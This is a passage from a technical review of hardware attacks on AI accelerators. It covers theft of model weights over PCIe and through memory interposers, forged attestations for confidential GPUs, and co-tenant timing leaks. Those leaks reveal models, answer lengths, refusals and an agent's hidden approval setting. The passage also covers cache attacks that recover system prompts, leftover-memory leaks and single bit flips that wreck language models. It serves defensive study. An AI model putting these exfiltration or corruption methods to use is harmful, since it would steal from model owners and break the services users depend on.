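| Network, 1 gigabit a second | 125 megabytes a second | 18 minutes 40 seconds |
| Network, 100 megabits a second | 12.5 megabytes a second | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| Network, 1 megabit a second | 125 kilobytes a second | 13 days |

Real copies are slower. Jain and colleagues give a time of about 45 seconds for extracting a 48-gigabyte model over a PCIe 4.0 link. At that rate, 140 gigabytes would take about 2 minutes 11 seconds, which is still short enough to fit into a maintenance visit.

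Carrying the data out is harder than reading it, at least for a remote attacker. Someone standing at the machine can leave with 140 gigabytes of weights on a memory card without being detected by a network monitor. A remote attacker has to send the weights over the operator's network, where they can stand out because the server's normal output is text, which takes up little space. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at about four characters each, sends out 40 kilobytes a second. Sending the weights at that same rate would double the server's outgoing traffic and take 40 days. Reducing the weights to 4 bits each beforehand would cut this to ten days but make the model somewhat less accurate. An operator can therefore lengthen a theft from minutes to weeks by limiting outgoing traffic to a little more than the answers need. The limit does nothing if the attacker can reach another route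 out, such as the connection used for backups.

### Hermes and the link to the GPU

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) described the first attack to recover whole models from a link. It considered a company that sells its model inside a locked-down computer for a yearly licence fee, and a customer who wants to steal the model and stop paying. The host and the GPU are each protected, but the PCIe link between them carries unencrypted data.

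The researchers first ran models they knew on the same kinds of GPU to learn what each type of layer looks like in PCIe traffic, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the format. They then attached a commercial protocol analyser, which engineers use to debug PCIe links, and recorded the victim model while it classified one image. Each recording held between one and four million packets, many of them out of order, and only 1% to 2% were useful. After sorting the packets, the researchers worked out the model's design by tracing which layer's output became which layer's input. The weights were in the traffic as plain numbers.

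| Victim model | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for handwritten digits | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% |

The copies matched the original models' accuracy on all three GPUs tested, over 10,000 test images, and each reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two models are identical, but nine matches out of nine, using numbers copied directly from the link, make another explanation unlikely. The copies lacked only the dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training and do nothing afterwards.

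The main obstacle was the size of the model. The analyser had 8 gigabytes of memory, half for each direction, and a 500-megabyte version of VGG16 already produced slightly more traffic than it could hold. Zhu and colleagues pointed to an analyser with 64 gigabytes and suggested capturing larger models in pieces over several runs, but they did not test this. A thief would also have to attach the analyser before the service starts, or wait for a restart, because a modern serving program sends the weights over PCIe only once, at startup.

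Nobody appears to have repeated the attack with a physical recorder on a large language model. Jain and colleagues reproduced it in software and recovered a small image classifier without loss. They logged the transfers inside the victim machine and replayed them as an eavesdropper would see them. The first defence Zhu and colleagues listed was encrypting the link, which was not possible on the GPUs of 2020. NVIDIA has since added link encryption, though Jain and colleagues say that most inference still runs without it.

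### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encrypting the data a chip reads from memory doesn't hide the addresses it reads from, because the chip has to send each address in a form the memory can decode. Each layer reads its own block of weights and writes its results, which the next layer then reads. When a region of memory changes from being written to being read, an observer has probably found the boundary between two layers. The length of a layer's block of weights gives the layer's size. For example, a layer with 1,024 × 1,024 weights of 16 bits each occupies 2 megabytes.

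*SparseLock* (2023) uses a Fourier transform, which finds repeating patterns in a signal, to work out a layer's dimensions from the loops in its memory accesses. With a related method, *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) fully recovered the structures of well-known image classifiers. Some attacks also recover weights. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a 2018 attack that found a network's structure and then its weights, although everything in memory was encrypted. Zhu and colleagues list its recovery of weights as only partial.

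Memory access patterns can also expose the user's input. *Privado* (2018) showed that a classifier trained on the addresses a network used could tell with high accuracy which class an encrypted image belonged to. The leak came mostly from the steps that set negative numbers to zero, where the addresses the program accessed depended on the data. This was a worst case, in which the attacker saw every address. A program that makes the same accesses for every input would not leak in this way.

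A chip can hide its memory addresses with oblivious RAM, which keeps moving and re-encrypting data so that repeated accesses to the same data look unrelated. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) put the extra memory traffic at up to ten times the original, which they consider impractical for GPUs. They also found that adding fake reads and writes barely reduced the attacker's accuracy. Designers therefore mostly accept that the network's structure will leak and concentrate on protecting the weights, which cost far more to replace.

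### How memory encryption works

The usual encryption method is AES, which encrypts 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. Zuo and colleagues call the simplest arrangement direct encryption: the memory controller encrypts each piece of data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it on return. Under one key, identical data always produces identical ciphertext (encrypted data), so an observer can spot repetitions. Every read also takes longer because decryption can't begin until the data has arrived.

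Counter mode avoids both problems. The controller feeds AES the data's address and a counter that increases with every write, and AES outputs a pad, a string of random-looking bits. The controller then XORs the pad with the data, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If the data is 01101001 and the pad is 11000101, the ciphertext is 10101100, and a second XOR with the pad restores the data. The controller can compute the pad while it waits for the data to arrive from memory, so decryption adds almost no delay.

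A pad must never serve twice. Naskar shows why with two weights, w₁ and w₂, encrypted under the same pad p:

(w₁ ⊕ p) ⊕ (w₂ ⊕ p) = w₁ ⊕ w₂

The pad cancels out, so the attacker reads w₁ directly wherever w₂ is zero. Engineers often set many of a network's weights to zero to save work.

Counters take up space and have to travel to and from memory themselves. Server processors from Intel and AMD do without them and mix only the address into the encryption. The same data at the same address therefore always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An earlier Intel system for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave this up to protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. With this change, the processor can also no longer recognise stale data, because an old ciphertext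 put back in its place still decrypts correctly.

### Confidential computing and attestation

An accelerator can't calculate with encrypted weights, so confidential computing on a GPU has to protect weights that arrive encrypted and are then decrypted. NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on the H100 and has published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from patents, the open parts of the driver and messages they intercepted.

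The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host's processor encrypts with a key that the operator can't read. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. When the GPU enters confidential mode, it blocks the host from most of its controls and from a protected region of its memory. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds and directions of traffic.

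To load a model, the virtual machine encrypts the weights and places them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both it and the GPU can access. The GPU fetches the weights, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into its protected region. The encryption changes with each message, so the GPU rejects old ones. The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, where only the access rules keep other programs from reaching them.

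None of this helps a customer whose operator only pretends to have such a machine. Customers therefore rely on attestation, a signed statement in which a chip, such as the H100, identifies its hardware and the software it is running.

1. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture and issues a certificate for it.
2. At start-up, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware, the software built into the device. It combines its secret with fingerprints of that firmware to make the key that will sign its reports.
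3. A checking program in the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU to NVIDIA and asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the last certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
4. The GPU signs a report with 64 fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
5. The program compares these with the values NVIDIA publishes. If they all match, the customer can let the GPU accept work.

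Gu and colleagues found leaks in NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode, but none that exposed weights. Commands between the driver and GPU are encrypted, but the data that organises them is not, so a hostile host can follow the commands and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. Large transfers take measurably longer, which hints at their size. The researchers also read about 4.2 million control addresses and found 1,042 that still returned values in confidential mode. They couldn't say whether this was dangerous without documentation from NVIDIA. They also couldn't assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because its software is closed-source. Their machine supported only one GPU in this mode, so they didn't test the links between GPUs.

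The analysis supports the claim that the H100 closes the link Hermes used. But the GPU's protection depends on the host's processor, and whoever breaks into the confidential virtual machine can reach everything the customer sends to the GPU. Researchers have broken into such machines with software alone. In XCA's *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) redirected the writes that AMD's security processor uses to set up its protections. The hypervisor could then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan.

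### Interposers in the host's memory

Other researchers have attacked the host with interposers, which plug into the sockets of memory modules. Interposers can therefore reach the ordinary server memory that the processor uses, but not the GPU's HBM, which has no sockets. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used an interposer to record which addresses an encrypted program visited. Chuang and colleagues estimated that this kind of equipment cost about $170,000, but recent devices are far cheaper.

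| Attack | Memory | Cost | What the interposer does | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Redirects addresses | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | Keys for signing attestations |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | Low, no figure given | Discards writes | Forged attestations on Intel TDX |

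The Battering RAM device behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. After someone flips a switch, it redirects requests for protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). According to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where the team works, the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. But the attack works only with DDR4 memory, which is older than the DDR5 in current servers.

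Chuang and colleagues built their DDR5 interposer with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, to steer the secret data to the one memory module under observation. Equal data gives equal ciphertext, so the researchers learned the ciphertext of certain known values and then recognised those values while an Intel program signed a document. This let them work out the program's secret key from a single signature. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

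With this key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a statement that any machine was a genuine protected one. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a service for chatting with a language model, then accepted a machine on which nothing was protected. Chuang and colleagues did not extract weights from a confidential GPU. They did not need to, because a model's owner who trusts the forged report will send the weights, and the key to decrypt them, to a machine that the attacker can read.

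*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploits the missing protection against stale data. Its interposer makes a memory module discard a write without the processor noticing, so the old contents stay in place and still decrypt correctly. On Intel's system, the researchers used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation. The device takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. The attacker must again control the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

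The chip makers did not dispute the findings on TEE.fail. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. A fix would require new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a fix as unrealistic in 2026.

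The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents machines in a guarded data centre and worries mainly about hackers and other customers. It is much less satisfactory for customers who chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator, because the operator has physical access to the machines. Some blockchain services accept any machine, anywhere in the world, that presents a valid attestation. After the disclosure, several began checking that machines are in known data centres or accepting only processors on a list. These checks make interposers harder to use, but they require customers to trust the data centre's physical security again.

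Hardware that resists physical tampering exists for other markets. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for AI in security-critical devices, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

### What protection costs

Encrypting memory slows an ordinary processor by about 5%, but it can slow a GPU much more because a GPU reads memory faster than encryption circuits can decrypt it. Zuo and colleagues compared GDDR memory that delivers at least 160 gigabytes a second with AES circuits that each decrypt about 8. Six such circuits can decrypt only 48 gigabytes a second. In their simulation of a GPU multiplying matrices, encryption reduced the number of instructions completed per clock cycle by 45% to 54%. Their design, SEAL, reduced the loss to between 5% and 7%, partly by leaving the least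 important weights unencrypted.

| Protection | Cost | Basis of the figure | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting all GPU memory (Zuo and colleagues) | 45–54% fewer instructions per cycle | Simulation | Access patterns |
| SEAL (Zuo and colleagues) | 5–7% fewer instructions per cycle | Simulation | Access patterns and the least important weights |
| Confidential computing | 10–20% more delay | Earlier studies cited by Jain and colleagues | Plain weights inside the GPU's package |
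| CloakLM (Jain and colleagues) | No measurable delay in normal running; 1.1 seconds per gigabyte at loading | Measurement on NVIDIA L40S GPUs | Plain weights in shuffled order |
| Tessera (Naskar) | 1.6% of memory bandwidth | Projection from measured delays | Access patterns, and weights that an attacker alters |

CloakLM, the software by Jain and colleagues, loads the layers in random order and scatters them across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pages, which it can reshuffle from time to time. It uses no encryption, and the serving program works as before because it keeps a map of the pages. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which increased the time needed to extract a 48-gigabyte model from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. With CloakLM, the 140-gigabyte model would take about two and a half minutes longer to load.

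To test CloakLM's shuffling, Jain and colleagues copied a GPU's memory and tried different orders of its pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. Those 64 megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, far too many to try. But many companies adapt a public model, and a cleverer thief could probably match each of their pages to the public page it still resembles. Jain and colleagues did not test such an attack, and they claim only to make theft harder. CloakLM also depends on a trustworthy host, so it does not replace confidential computing.

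Tessera is Naskar's design for phones, cars and other small devices. The weights stay encrypted in shared memory, and a circuit beside the accelerator decrypts them in counter mode, 64 bytes at a time, as they enter the chip. On three devices, computing the pad needed for decryption took between 4 and 17 billionths of a second, and fetching data from memory took between 39 and 72, so the pad would always be ready first. Decrypting in small pieces also reduces data movement, because a system that must decrypt a whole 4,096-byte page moves 32 times too much data when the accelerator needs only 128 bytes. But nobody has built the chip, and Naskar timed AES in software on existing processors, so the 1.6% is an idealised estimate.

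If Naskar's figures are roughly right, they also cast doubt on the view of Jain and colleagues that encrypting HBM would be too slow to be practical. Naskar's figure for AES is half a trillionth of a joule per bit. At a Blackwell Ultra's 8 terabytes a second, that is 32 watts, which is small for a data-centre GPU. The circuits would take up about 14 square millimetres. A real design would also have to manage counters for data that changes, such as activations. Tessera avoids this because weights stay the same during inference.

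Tessera does not yet detect tampering, which Naskar calls the most important gap in the design. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the weight. Someone who can write to the memory could therefore change a 16-bit weight from 0.5 to 32,768 without the key, and the accelerator would still use it.

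## What one user of a shared accelerator can learn about another

A co-tenant, who has no probe and does not control the host, can only run his own programs on the shared hardware, time them and read the memory he receives. Two programs that need the same part of a machine slow each other down, an effect called contention, so the attacker can infer the victim's patterns of activity from his own delays. If the system hands memory from one program to the next without clearing it, he may also find actual numbers that the victim's program left there.

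### How users share an accelerator

Under time slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at once and gives each a share of the arithmetic units. The programs still share memory controllers and caches, the small, fast stores for recently used data, according to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025). NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) mode also divides the memory system, but *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) reports that all partitions share the last-level translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations of programs' addresses into physical locations.

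| Arrangement | What each user has alone | What users still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | The arithmetic units, for a moment at a time | Caches, memory and the schedule |
| MPS | Some of the arithmetic units | Caches and memory controllers |
| MIG | Arithmetic units, most caches and memory controllers | Last-level TLB, PCIe bandwidth and, between containers, the driver |
| Whole GPUs in one server | A GPU and its memory | Host memory and, in some servers, links between GPUs |
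| Divided FPGA | A region of circuits | The power supply |

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that researchers built a covert channel through the shared TLB, in which two cooperating programs pass messages by deliberately delaying each other. This shows that a partition leaks, but experiments on victims that don't cooperate are better evidence of what an attacker could learn.

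### Reading a model's design from delays

Liu, Zuzak and colleagues concluded in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that sharing processors and GPUs reveals a network's structure but not its weights, because the values of the weights usually don't affect how the program runs. One attack they describe, DeepRecon, used the processor's cache to detect which library functions a victim called, then compared the resulting sequence of layers with published designs. Another, MoSConS, shared a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti with the victim and identified its layers from the delays as the GPU switched between programs. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that such an attacker runs several small programs to slow the victim down and get more measurements per layer. The attacker then trains neural networks to convert the delays into layer types and sizes.

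These methods have since become more precise. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called TIMESLICE-SANDWICH that recovered the design of a trained network with an F1 score of 94.4% (a measure that combines the rates of missed and false detections). The paper adapts that attack's measuring program to target AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks. The aim was to learn whether an operator's hidden instructions told the agent to ask a person before consequential actions, such as deleting files, or to go ahead without asking.

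The agent ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The hidden instruction affected which experts the model used, even when the task was the same. The serving software ran each selected expert as a separate step, so the instruction also affected the processing time. In one test, the cautious setting was about 80 milliseconds faster.

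The attacker's program shared an A100 GPU with the agent, repeatedly ran a short loop and recorded when it took longer. It identified the setting in 94% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Even on tasks where both settings led to the same decision, it was right 89% of the time. But the attacker knew both candidate instructions, the exact task and the order of the requests, and had practised with both settings on that task. The measurements also increased the agent's typical processing time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. Longer pauses between measurements reduced this to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 63%.

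### Timing across hardware partitions

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found contention between MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. The GPU can use the processor's memory directly, and counters record how often it does so. After 256 accesses to a region, the driver (the software that operates the GPU) moves data from that region into the GPU's own memory. All partitions use the same counters, and users in separate containers on one machine also share the driver. The attacker triggers such moves with his own data and times them, because they take longer when the driver is busy with the victim's requests.

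From these delays, the researchers identified which of 20 language models the victim was running with about 94% accuracy. They then trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on a GH200 from the cloud company Lambda. Accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 5% for guessing. This second test relied on the burst of activity while a model loads, so an attacker who arrived after the service had started would have missed it.

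They also estimated the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested this on only one small model, Gemma 3 1B, with one request at a time. They inferred the answer's length from when the victim's program appeared to shut down, but a normal server doesn't shut down after each answer.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. It described the leakage as coarse and pointed out that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues correctly replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink, but the results so far fit NVIDIA's description of the leakage as coarse.

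### Timing across separate GPUs

Users who each rent a whole GPU can still contend for host memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the attacker and the victim on different GPUs in one server. Both GPUs reached the host's memory through the same memory controller. The attacker repeatedly timed reads from his own block of host memory, and the reads slowed down when the victim's GPU wrote to many different places in host memory.

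The number of places written to mattered more than the amount of data. At 4 gigabytes a second, writes spread over a large region delayed the attacker's reads by 80 nanoseconds, while writes to a small region had almost no effect. The likely cause is the IOMMU, the hardware that translates a GPU's addresses into locations in host memory. When a GPU writes to more places, the IOMMU has to look up more translations, which it reads from the same host memory. On the researchers' workstation, the signal disappeared when they switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it on again.

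The victims were language models that kept some of their weights in host memory, as operators do when a model doesn't fit in GPU memory. Longer answers take longer to generate, so how long the delays lasted indicated the answer's length. For five models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, the correlation between the answers' ranking by estimated length and their true ranking was between 0.95 and 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match.

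These figures count only the trials in which the attacker could tell where one request ended and the next began. With the larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine trials, and requests a second or less apart merged into one. The researchers had also fixed the length of each answer. When they let a model decide when to stop, up to 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

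The timings also sometimes revealed that a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. Accuracy was 96% on a Qwen model with half a billion weights. On one with 14 billion, it was 65% and 82% in two trials, and the third trial failed. The method did not work on Mistral-7B, which answered almost every forbidden question at full length.

The attack failed against vLLM running with LMCache, a production system that moves only its cache of earlier results to host memory. In four tests, one of them with 48 simultaneous requests, the attacker could not even tell whether the model was active. Song and colleagues suggest that the system's writes come in bursts too short to cause a measurable delay. The main targets are therefore models that constantly need host memory because they don't fit on their GPU.

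### Sensing a neighbour's power use on an FPGA

Users who share an FPGA have separate circuits but a common power supply, so heavy activity in one user's circuits slightly lowers the voltage in the other users' circuits. *MERCURY* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used this voltage drop to attack NVIDIA's Deep Learning Accelerator, an open design that other companies can build into their products. The researchers put the accelerator on an FPGA next to a sensor circuit that runs more slowly as the voltage drops. They then trained a neural network to convert the sensor's readings during a single inference into a sequence of layers.

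The abstract gives an error rate below 1%, but in testing the better of two methods had an error rate of 2% on networks for handwritten digits, and the best result on networks for small colour photographs was 15%. The training and test traces appear to come from the same 160 networks, so the experiment doesn't prove that the attack would work on a network outside that set. The attack also doesn't recover the size of fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output.

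A cloud customer may not be able to choose where on the chip their sensor goes. In a separate test, moving the sensor raised the error from 14% to between 25% and 51%. Adding training traces from each position lowered the error to between 15% and 23%.

### Choosing from a known list

| Study | Hardware | What the attacker learned | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | A100 GPU | The agent's approval setting | 2 settings | 94% correct |
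| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200, separate partitions | Which language model | 20 models | 94% correct; 72% on another provider's machine |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200, separate partitions | Tokens processed | No list | Average error of 4.6 tokens |
| Song and colleagues | Separate RTX PRO GPUs | Length of each answer | No list | Correlation of 0.95 to 0.998 when requests could be separated |
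| Song and colleagues | Separate RTX PRO GPUs | Whether the model refused | 2 outcomes | 65% to 96% where it worked |
| Yan and colleagues | FPGA | Sequence of layers | 16 types of layer | 2% to 15% error with the better method |

In four of these six results, the attacker only had to choose from a list he already had, though in the last case he had to do so for each layer. The two estimates of length also required practice recordings. Lin and colleagues, who used Rowhammer to read a co-tenant's weights directly, likewise identified the model's family from a list of four.

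Identifying a model helps an attacker most when the model is public, because the attacker can then download its weights and study its weaknesses. Identifying a private model reveals little more than its general design. Jain and colleagues therefore rate timing attacks as much weaker than attacks that recover weights.

### Prompts and training data

An attacker can also learn about other people's prompts by using the same chatbot service, without running a program on its accelerator. The service can reuse cached results for a prompt's opening across users, so an answer that starts unusually quickly suggests someone has already sent the same opening. This lets the attacker test guesses about what others have written. Fu and colleagues cite Early Bird, a 2025 attack in which an ordinary user recovered parts of a service's confidential system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the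 model. Song and colleagues cite SpliceLeak, which recovers prompts from services that add retrieved documents and reuse the cached results for them. A separate cache for each customer would stop one customer from testing guesses about another's prompts this way, but the server would have to repeat some calculations.

The mixture-of-experts design can expose prompts too. Fu and colleagues report that an attack called MoEcho recovered information about prompts and responses from each expert's workload, measured through the processor's caches and the GPU's performance counters.

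A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. The attacker trains substitute models on similar data, learns how their outputs differ between records they were and weren't trained on, and looks for the same difference in the victim's outputs. Yan and colleagues found that the attack worked better when the substitutes used the design recovered from the FPGA than when they used any of three random designs.

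In this experiment, the hardware leak revealed only the model's design, and the evidence of membership came from the model's ordinary outputs. The victim model, a classifier for handwritten digits, was trained on just 2,500 images, which probably made the attack easier because models tend to memorise small training sets more closely.

### Leftover data

*CUDA Leaks* (2013) found that a program on some older NVIDIA GPUs could read another program's memory, even while that other program was still using it. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed a related flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. A GPU has small, fast stores called local memory beside its arithmetic units. The affected GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so any program that could use the GPU could copy what the previous one had left there.

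Trail of Bits, a security company, tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google found it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the Intel GPUs in the test did not leak.

The researchers demonstrated the danger by eavesdropping on a chatbot on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT card. The chatbot used a model with seven billion weights, run in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. About 181 megabytes leaked during each query, which is not enough to reconstruct the whole calculation. The attack therefore assumes that the victim uses a public model, which the attacker can identify from fragments of its weights and download. The activations that enter the last layer, only about 4 kilobytes, leaked in full. The attacker can run them through the public model's last layer to obtain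 the next token of the answer.

The recovered text followed the chatbot's response closely, with some repeated, missing or wrong words. For example, it wrongly included "Facebook" when the response mentioned similar names such as Google and Amazon. Trail of Bits gave no error rate. It also assumed that the attacker could identify the model, and it replaced one of llama.cpp's multiplication routines with its own to simplify the attack. The result is strong evidence that a chatbot's answers can leak through local memory, but weaker evidence that the unmodified program was equally exposed.

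Trail of Bits saw the leak on Linux servers with several users, even between containers. It thought large cloud companies were less likely to be affected, because they usually give each customer a whole GPU or a physical partition.

Vendors fixed some devices before others. Apple fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked in January 2024. Qualcomm patched some devices, and Imagination released a fix in December 2023. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new mode that stops programs from running in parallel and clears the GPU's registers between them. The mode is off by default because it slows down GPUs that several programs would otherwise use at once. AMD began releasing it in May 2024 and planned some Windows drivers for October 2025.

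AMD disclosed another such flaw in February 2025. According to AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, its Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear the GPU's main memory, which is much larger than local memory. Linux 6.10 includes a fix, and AMD lists its Instinct data-centre chips as unaffected.

### How well the defences work

Giving each customer a whole GPU stopped the attack on the agent's approval setting. When Fu and colleagues ran their measuring program on the server's other GPU, it detected no activity. To stop the attack through host memory, customers also need separate memory controllers. On a server with two processors, a victim delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones.

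MIG blocked the timing program of Fu and colleagues because it separates the arithmetic units. It did not block the one in *PAGE404*, because partitions still share the access counters and the driver. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose dividing those as well, but nobody has tested this. Fu and colleagues also sent 25,920 bits between partitions without an error by having one program vary its power use while another read the circuit board's power meter. This again required a cooperating sender.

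Clearing memory removes leftover data if no other program can run first, but it doesn't prevent leaks through contention. The NVIDIA and Intel GPUs that Trail of Bits tested returned only zeros. The open-source Mesa drivers for AMD GPUs also cleared local memory, but they used a separate program to do it, and an attacker's program could run just before that one.

Liu and colleagues list less precise timers as a defence but give no test results. How much this defence would help probably depends on the attack. In the attack by Song and colleagues, an active language model delayed reads by only about 6 nanoseconds on one workstation, so a coarser clock would make the attack harder unless the attacker timed long series of reads. The loop used by Fu and colleagues ran more than a tenth of a millisecond longer when the agent was active, which an attacker could still detect easily with a clock accurate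 only to a microsecond.

A victim can also disguise its activity by writing to extra places in host memory so that its transfers look alike. When Song and colleagues tested this with 64 megabytes of padding, the accuracy of an attacker who had adapted to the defence fell from 96% to 70%. With 256 megabytes, it fell to 47%, no better than guessing. They did not measure how much the padding would slow a real service.

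Fu and colleagues instead removed the secret from the model. A separate program applied the approval rule after the model had proposed an action, so the GPU did the same work under either setting. The attacker's accuracy fell from 96% to 38%, counting cases where the attacker could not guess as errors. But the researchers gave this program reliable information about what each action was and whether the user had authorised it, which a working agent would have to work out for itself.

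## Simulations of how few flipped bits ruin a model

The attacks described so far copy data and leave the model working. To ruin the model, an attacker has to change something, and the smallest possible change is one flipped bit. Researchers mostly study such flips by simulating them on a software copy of the model.

### What a flip does to a weight

A number in the FP16 format has a sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a number e from 0 to 31, and ten fraction bits that form a number f from 0 to 1,023. Its value is normally

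(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

The weight 0.5 has e = 14 and f = 0. The top exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it raises e to 30 and the weight to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Nearly every weight below 1 has a 0 there, and the flip multiplies it by 65,536. A weight of 1.0 has e = 15, which the flip raises to 31, an exponent the format reserves for infinity and for results that are not numbers. Only weights of 2 or more shrink, because their top exponent bit is already 1. Most weights in a trained network are well below 1, so this flip almost always makes them far larger.

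By contrast, flipping a bit in an 8-bit integer weight can't take it much beyond the largest value already in its group, because quantization software usually sets the scale factor so that the largest weight in a group becomes 127 or −127. The top bit of an 8-bit integer counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the top bit of 5 (00000101) gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123.

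### How the error spreads

Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. If a flip changes one weight by Δw, and that weight multiplies an input x, the output changes by

Δy = x × Δw

If the input is 0.2, the jump from 0.5 to 32,768 changes the output by about 6,550. In a fully connected network, every output of the next layer includes that wrong number multiplied by a weight, so all of the next layer's outputs are wrong.

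Language models also rescale their activations between layers, typically by dividing them by their root mean square, a kind of average size. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations of about 1 and a flip turns one of them into 6,550. The root mean square rises from 1 to about 102. After the division, the wrong activation is still 64, while the correct ones shrink to 0.01, and little of the prompt's information survives. Infinity is worse, because subtracting infinity from infinity gives a result that is not a number, and any further arithmetic with that result also fails to give a number. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) point out in *SBFA* that this can stop the program with an error, which makes the attack easy to notice.

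A flip in an 8-bit weight changes it much less, so the damage depends more on the input x. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026), which mainly proposes a defence, traced several collapses of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, to weights that multiply the same activation. That activation reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same change to a weight did about 30 times as much damage there.

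The simulations measured damage as perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens that remain plausible when a model predicts the next one. One flipped sign bit raised OPT-125M's perplexity from 25 to 2,480. Single flips also raised Llama-2-7B's from 5.2 to 21,800 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 6.1 to 428,000. In all three models, the damaged weight multiplied one of the most extreme activations in its layer.

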